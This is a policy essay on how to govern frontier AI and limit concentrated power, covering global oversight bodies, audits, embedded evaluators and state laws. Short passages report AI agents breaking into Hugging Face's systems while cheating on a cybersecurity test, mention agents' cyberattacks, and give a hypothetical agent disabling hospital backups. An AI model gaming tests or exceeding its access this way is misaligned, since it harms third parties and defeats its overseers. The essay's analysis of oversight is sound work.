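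In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people. Punishment wouldn't deter them, so the police would have to stop them in advance. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI scans the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Since one country's refusal could doom the rest, a global authority would have to make every country take part.

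Bostrom says his vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He declines to weigh that reason against the drawbacks, and he does not recommend such a system. He concedes that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the government might forbid the experiments that could show a better way.

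Some critics answer that new technology also brings new defences. Cheap vaccines and better masks could protect people from an engineered virus without surveillance, so faster invention might make the world safer. These critics underestimate how long a defence takes to spread, since a single attack could succeed before a vaccine reaches the billions of people who need it. Bostrom also assumes in his example that no adequate defence is available.

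The critics make a stronger case when they doubt that a world government would use its power well. Many governments know that their farm subsidies waste money and damage the environment, but pay them anyway because farmers lobby effectively. A world government could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. It would also have reasons to silence opponents, hold back inventions that might help them, and develop dangerous weapons of its own in order to stay in power. And it is hard to see who could make it give up emergency powers once the emergency had passed.

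Frontier AI takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that satellites can see. Nobody can yet build it at home, so inspectors can watch data centres and leave everyone else alone. At a sixfold yearly improvement, that barrier to building it at home would soon begin to disappear. Governments that set up a compute inspectorate should therefore decide in advance what it may do when its threshold approaches the power of a home computer. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar demand of anyone who proposes strict controls.

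### Limits on the body's powers

A founding treaty could confine an AI body to a short list of dangers and let its powers expire unless members renewed them. Chemical weapons inspections show that both limits can have drawbacks. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a temporary team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, because the OPCW's mandate then covered whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal, and it closed in November. The next June, OPCW members had good reason to widen the organisation's mandate, and they did so openly, voting 82 to 24 to let it name the culprits itself.

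An expiry date can also reduce a great power's control. Forethought recommends an interim arrangement like Intelsat's. The United States started with 61% of the votes under Intelsat's interim agreements, but the permanent agreements that replaced them in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. An AI project might not get the same chance to renegotiate, because a member that had gained a decisive lead in the meantime would have little reason to bargain.

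The right to leave protects states from an oversight body that misuses its power, but it also protects states that break the rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal after three months' notice, and a developer can finish a large training run in less time. States could agree that obligations incurred during membership continue after a member leaves, as they do at the International Criminal Court. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but police in Manila arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025 on the court's warrant for crimes allegedly committed before the country left.

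It is hard for voting rules to protect both large and small members. With one vote for each country, Barbados would have more than a thousand times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought prefers weighted votes, and would fix the weights so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, enough to block them. A reform agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more weight took effect only in 2016 because Congress delayed its approval. The European Union usually requires approval from 55% of member governments representing 65% of the population. An AI body could use a similar double majority for lasting rules and let its director act alone for a few days in an emergency.

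Courts can restrain even the UN Security Council. In 2001 the Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European rules that applied the freeze to him, because he had been unable to defend himself. The Council then created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and removed Kadi from its sanctions list in 2012. But if courts in every country could suspend an AI body's orders, a developer would look for the slowest or friendliest one. A single international court would avoid that, as long as member states kept appointing judges. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal court, and by December 2019 the court had too few judges to hear new cases.

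Courts and voters can judge an oversight body's decisions better if it publishes its reasons. The Financial Action Task Force publishes its evaluations of countries' defences against money laundering. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps much of what its inspectors learn confidential, partly because states would otherwise tell it less. If an AI inspectorate explained exactly how it had found a secret data centre, it would help others hide theirs. It could publish its legal reasons immediately and show the technical evidence only to judges and legislators with security clearance.

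Dividing an oversight body's work between organisations would reduce conflicts of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics said that promotion had weakened regulation. *Taking control* proposes combining similar roles in one AI project. If one organisation wrote the standards and another inspected, an inspector could not rewrite a rule to catch an unpopular company. But the rules would adapt more slowly, because inspectors who discovered a new way to cheat would have to persuade the other organisation to change them.

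### Several bodies instead of one

Some researchers would divide authority much further through polycentric governance, in which several independent centres with overlapping authority make rules, compete and learn from each other. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will come to be governed by a regime complex, a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy already has one, which includes UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and networks of cities.

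Carnegie lists three advantages of dividing oversight among several institutions: each can work on a different problem, membership can vary with the problem, and countries can start with informal agreements instead of waiting for a treaty. For example, a small group of countries with large data centres might agree on inspections while the whole UN discussed access to AI. No single director could control all the institutions, and a company that captured one would still face the others.

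Overlap can also improve decisions, depending on how the bodies combine their findings. Suppose an inspectorate misses 30% of forbidden training runs and wrongly stops 5% of permitted ones. If three such inspectorates work independently and any one of them can stop a run, together they miss only about 3% of forbidden runs but wrongly stop 14% of permitted ones. If two of the three must agree, they miss 22% of forbidden runs and wrongly stop fewer than 1% of permitted ones. The second rule does better than a single inspectorate on both counts. The advantage would shrink if all three relied on the same chip records or the same American intelligence.

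Having several bodies can also leave gaps, duplicate work and make it unclear who is to blame for a failure. Carnegie warns that dissatisfied countries may go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever institution suits them. In the 1980s the United States, unhappy with the UN agency for intellectual property, moved negotiations on stronger patent and copyright rules into world trade talks, where it had more leverage. China could similarly take AI standards to an organisation in Shanghai while the United States took them to its allies. Carnegie suggests that countries agree on shared principles early, but considers cyberspace a warning of how far great-power rivalry can fragment the rules.

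Narayanan and Kapoor favour having several regulators, ideally competing ones, but admit that this requires many decision makers to work well together, which the American government finds difficult. They also say that having several regulators would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

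## What can limit concentration without a global regulator?

A country can start limiting concentrated AI power without a treaty. Its competition authority can block a merger, its legislature can require audits, and its universities can run their own chips. Each measure works against some routes to concentration but does little about others.

### Mergers, clouds and chips

Merger control can stop a company from buying its rivals or a supplier they depend on. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs Nvidia's competitors also use. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. Merger law works less well against partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, in which a supplier can gain influence without taking control. Legislators could narrow that gap by requiring companies to notify the authorities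 of very large or exclusive compute contracts, as they already must for large mergers.

Other rules restrain companies that are already dominant. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to let customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. That helps a developer whose provider raises prices, but only if another provider has spare chips. A stronger rule would require cloud companies to supply outside developers on the same terms as their own AI teams.

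A cloud company could get around such a rule. Suppose it has 100,000 chips to allocate, and its own team asks for 60,000 while outside developers ask for 80,000. If it rations chips in proportion to the requests, the outsiders get about 57,000. But if its own team inflates its request to 160,000, the outsiders get only about 33,000. To challenge this, an official would have to know how many chips an AI laboratory really needs.

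Competition cases are also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini AI app, which hadn't existed when the case began. The judge also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. At the recent rate, the lead in frontier AI would change hands more than 30 times in five years.

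### Public computing

Public computing programmes give people outside the big companies somewhere to build and test models. The United States began a pilot for a national research resource in 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Isambard would take about 17 months, running nothing else, to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It can support a great deal of academic research but can't compete with the leading developers.

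A public cluster might be more valuable for investigating those developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. With public chips and an open-weight model, an investigator could do some of this work without help from the company being investigated.

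California's SB 53 created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In November 2026, an expert panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom suggested funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The surcharge might not raise much. If companies spent $50 million a year on audits, a 10% surcharge would bring in $5 million, enough to buy about 160 H100 chips at 2025 prices, without covering electricity or staff. It would also make audits more expensive, which is a bad idea while they remain voluntary.

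### Publishing the weights

Open-weight models make it harder for a developer or a government to cut off people's access to AI. A capable model running on a court's own server would keep working through an order like the one that took Fable offline in June 2026.

Dean Ball told Wiblin that he entered AI policy partly to defend open models, and that his deeper worry was concentrated power. In public he mostly argued that open models help innovation, because that persuaded people. He thinks a $50 trillion AI company would be "a really big problem for us", and compares the danger to South Korea, where he says about 30 families own companies responsible for around 60% of the economy.

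The objection to open models is that nobody can recall a dangerous one after its developer publishes the weights. Ball would accept imperfect protection at several stages. Most developers would follow inexpensive safety practices, intelligence agencies would look for malicious users, and companies that make custom DNA would check their customers and screen their orders. He admits that customers can evade the screening, so he also wants systems that detect outbreaks early. He says that guaranteeing nobody could ever misuse an open model would require massive government intrusion into private life.

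That answer is convincing for harms that people can contain after they start. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, because the first victims are infected before anyone detects the outbreak. A developer could reduce the danger by keeping a new model closed for some months while testers look for dangerous abilities and others prepare defences. Open models already trail the best closed ones by about four months, so some of this delay happens without a rule. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights instead of restricting them. Officials can use what they learn to decide whether to restrict later models, but they can't recall weights that are already public.

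### Disclosure and audits in the American states

California can regulate many developers directly, because 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. According to the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition, partly by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

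Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act are similar laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

These laws make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model, but they have weaknesses. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so a developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

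In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may check AI developers' work. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. An auditor can't evaluate its own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 813 lets the state give auditors with expertise in AI risk a further credential as "independent verification organisations".

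Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides an incentive instead, by making an audit that followed a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The audited company may pay the auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill as premature and complained that it had too few safeguards to ensure auditors were competent and credible.

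The rule on payment doesn't stop an auditor from hoping for repeat business. A METR employee told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The governor's panel therefore suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues, suggests that this can help. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the assignment mattered. A smoke reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

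The panel would also require independent testing and let the state order a dangerous model to shut down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes an order that would take effect immediately but that the developer could ask a court to suspend. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, withdraw the order once the danger passed, and investigate what happened. A governor could still abuse this power, but a developer would have a much clearer way to fight back than Anthropic had in June. Legislators have not adopted any of these recommendations, and they could not introduce bills until 7 December.

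### Whistleblowers and models that stay inside

An audit can miss what a company withholds, so someone inside has to be willing to report it. SB 53 prohibits large developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. The panel wants to extend this protection to contractors and former employees, which would help because laboratories use many contractors and people often speak more freely after they leave.

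Protection against dismissal doesn't remove the financial risk. An engineer whose shares haven't vested could lose millions by resigning in protest, and might doubt that a court would restore them years later. American securities law deals with a similar problem by paying informants 10% to 30% of the money collected in large enforcement cases. Such a reward for AI whistleblowers would be modest if penalties were as low as California's. State law also can't protect someone who reveals classified information about a federal project.

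Whistleblowers and inspectors matter most for models that a company uses internally but does not release. According to the California Legislature, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts those reports from public-records requests, so officials can learn about a problem that voters and journalists cannot.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can miss. METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,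 thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but a reader can't tell which reason applies to which redaction. Under the California panel's proposal, licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, so at least one public body could judge whether the redactions were justified.

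The panel also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. It would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A limit would close one route to a lasting lead, but it would be hard to enforce because an engineer using AI to write code and an AI system directing the research may use the same chips in much the same way.

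### Limits on government use

None of this stops a government from using AI against its opponents. Legislators can set limits through purchasing rules or through laws that bind every agency. In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend new certifications for state contractors, which could require companies to explain their safeguards against unlawful surveillance and detention. Mondaq's *California Publishes Executive Order On AI* (2026) adds that a state security officer must review new federal decisions to label a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the label improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company.

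That weakens one way for the federal government to punish a developer, although California can't replace the Pentagon as a customer. Congress could do more by writing into law the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic tried to secure by contract. These limits would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, though a secret programme could still violate them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

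In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could read internal discussions and watch a model change during training, while an ordinary tester might see only a nearly finished product for a week.

Anthropic has so far gone further. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to, but cannot veto METR's findings. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical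 weapons, needed approval to publish.

Evaluators can have financial ties to the developers they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access and computing credits from developers. Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, for the work. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems right, because a consultancy that depends on selling Claude to its clients has a strong reason not to alarm those clients.

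OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, but thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's pledge:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, a narrower study than METR had proposed.
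- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, which is useful, but readers won't know what the employee said.

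Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is true, an employee who read about the dismissals might say less to Apollo.

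Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six embedded evaluators can't audit a frontier laboratory. He contrasts them with the teams of government examiners who work inside large banks. But a team's legal position matters more than its size. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, and their agency can order it to change. Embedded evaluators can tell the public about a danger, but a company that dislikes their report can decline to invite them back.

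### Joint tests, mutual recognition and incident reports

Governments have their own evaluators too. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and in November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network that also included Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. The British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release that autumn. Network members have tested models together in different languages. They can pool expertise without giving any institute authority over another country's companies.

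Joint tests are useful partly because small choices in how a test is run can change its result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt. An institute that allows five attempts will see it succeed at least once about 23% of the time, and one that allows 50 will see it succeed at least once about 92% of the time. If the institutes belong to different governments, those governments could then publish conflicting warnings about the same model.

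If countries agreed on common methods for evaluating AI, they could recognise each other's evaluations, as chemical regulators have done with safety tests since 1981 through the OECD. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a pesticide by the agreed methods, the others must accept the data, but each can still decide whether to allow the pesticide. SB 813 includes a domestic version of this arrangement, under which the state must, where practicable, accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements.

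If institutes recognize each other's test results, one institute's mistake can spread to every country that relies on it. Developers might also take their models to the most lenient institute, so members would need to check each other's work and repeat a few tests. They would also need access that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill, because an institute can't test a model the company refuses to hand over. China was not a member when the network began.

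Shared incident reports would reach more countries at little cost. If a British hospital discovered that an AI agent had disabled its backups, a warning could reach hospitals in Kenya the same day. The reports would need common definitions, but California, New York and the EU use different ones. Companies may also report less if they expect a competitor, a prosecutor or a hacker to read every detail. Aviation regulators reduce that fear by keeping some reports confidential and publishing the lessons. This approach would suit accidents better than deliberate abuses of power.

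### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who served on California's panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious role for private organisations. In what they call regulatory markets, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which one. Competition gives the regulators a reason to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government supervises a few regulators instead of hundreds of developers.

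SB 813 began close to this idea. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the 2025 draft would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified models would have had immunity from civil claims for harm. The final law gives no immunity, which was a sensible change because a mistaken certificate would have left injured people without a remedy and made the company less careful.

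The main danger is that private regulators compete to be lenient. Suppose a regulator can win a client worth $5 million by ignoring a problem, but would lose $40 million if the government revoked its licence. If the government has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected loss is $4 million, so leniency is profitable. If better supervision raises that chance to 20%, the expected loss is $8 million and leniency is unprofitable. The government therefore still needs experts who can recognise a bad test, even though the market was supposed to help solve the problem of finding them.

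Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and could take the next deal to a competitor. California's idea of having officials assign auditors would remove much of the temptation to please clients, but also most of the choice that makes regulatory markets competitive. A state could compromise by letting companies choose their regulator for routine work and assigning one for the riskiest models.

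### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball also favours some private governance, but he would have governments regulate the companies that build frontier models instead of relying on thresholds for training compute, which he thinks will become outdated. A law could, for example, apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover how the company protects its model weights, manages internal use and responds to warnings, whichever model it was training.

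A spending threshold suits concentration better than a compute threshold. A company can gain power by running thousands of copies of an old model or keeping a new one secret, and neither requires another large training run. A spending threshold also doesn't have to fall as training becomes more efficient, so a university wouldn't come under the rules merely because its old chips could do more. Anthropic would be far above the example threshold of $1 billion.

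Rules that cover only companies above a spending threshold might miss a dangerous model from a small company. If training keeps getting cheaper, a developer with a $20 million budget could eventually produce a model that now costs hundreds of millions and remain outside the rules. A large company might also move research into partnerships that each spend less than the threshold, unless the law counted them together. SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Lawmakers could keep a few rules for dangerous capabilities and place most of the burden on the biggest companies.

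### What national measures cannot reach

Even if a democracy adopted all of these measures, it couldn't compel another country to do the same. California has no authority over a Beijing laboratory that doesn't do business in California, and Norway can't send auditors to California. A group of democracies could make access to their markets depend on common tests, but that wouldn't affect a military project that doesn't sell anything.

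Defenders of the national approach reply that a global regulator would have the same problem if the United States and China refused to join. National measures can start now, and a legislature can repeal one that fails. This is a strong reply to anyone who compares existing laws with an ideal world body that every government obeys, but it doesn't help a country facing risks from another country that hasn't yet acted.

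Harm that crosses borders is harder to address. If an agent built in one country shuts down banks in ten others, audits in those ten would have done little to prevent it, and the victims might have to sue abroad. Ball would say that governments rarely solve such problems completely and instead combine partial solutions. Stronger bank software would limit the damage whoever built the agent, and sharing reports of the attack would help the next country prepare. That may be enough for banks, since they can restore their records. The case for binding international rules is strongest for threats like a fast-spreading engineered virus, which could kill many people before any country's defences worked.

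A government can also turn these measures to its own ends or decline to use them. A president might drop a competition case against a friendly company, give public chips to loyal researchers or use an audit to harass a critic. Defenders of the measures answer that power in a democracy rarely lies with one enforcer. In the week that Newsom released his panel's recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, which did not require permission from Washington. The European Commission can fine American developers, and private victims can sue. Congress could still override the state laws, and a president could ignore the courts, though many officials would have to go along. An international inspectorate wouldn't help much against such a president, who could refuse its inspectors visas.
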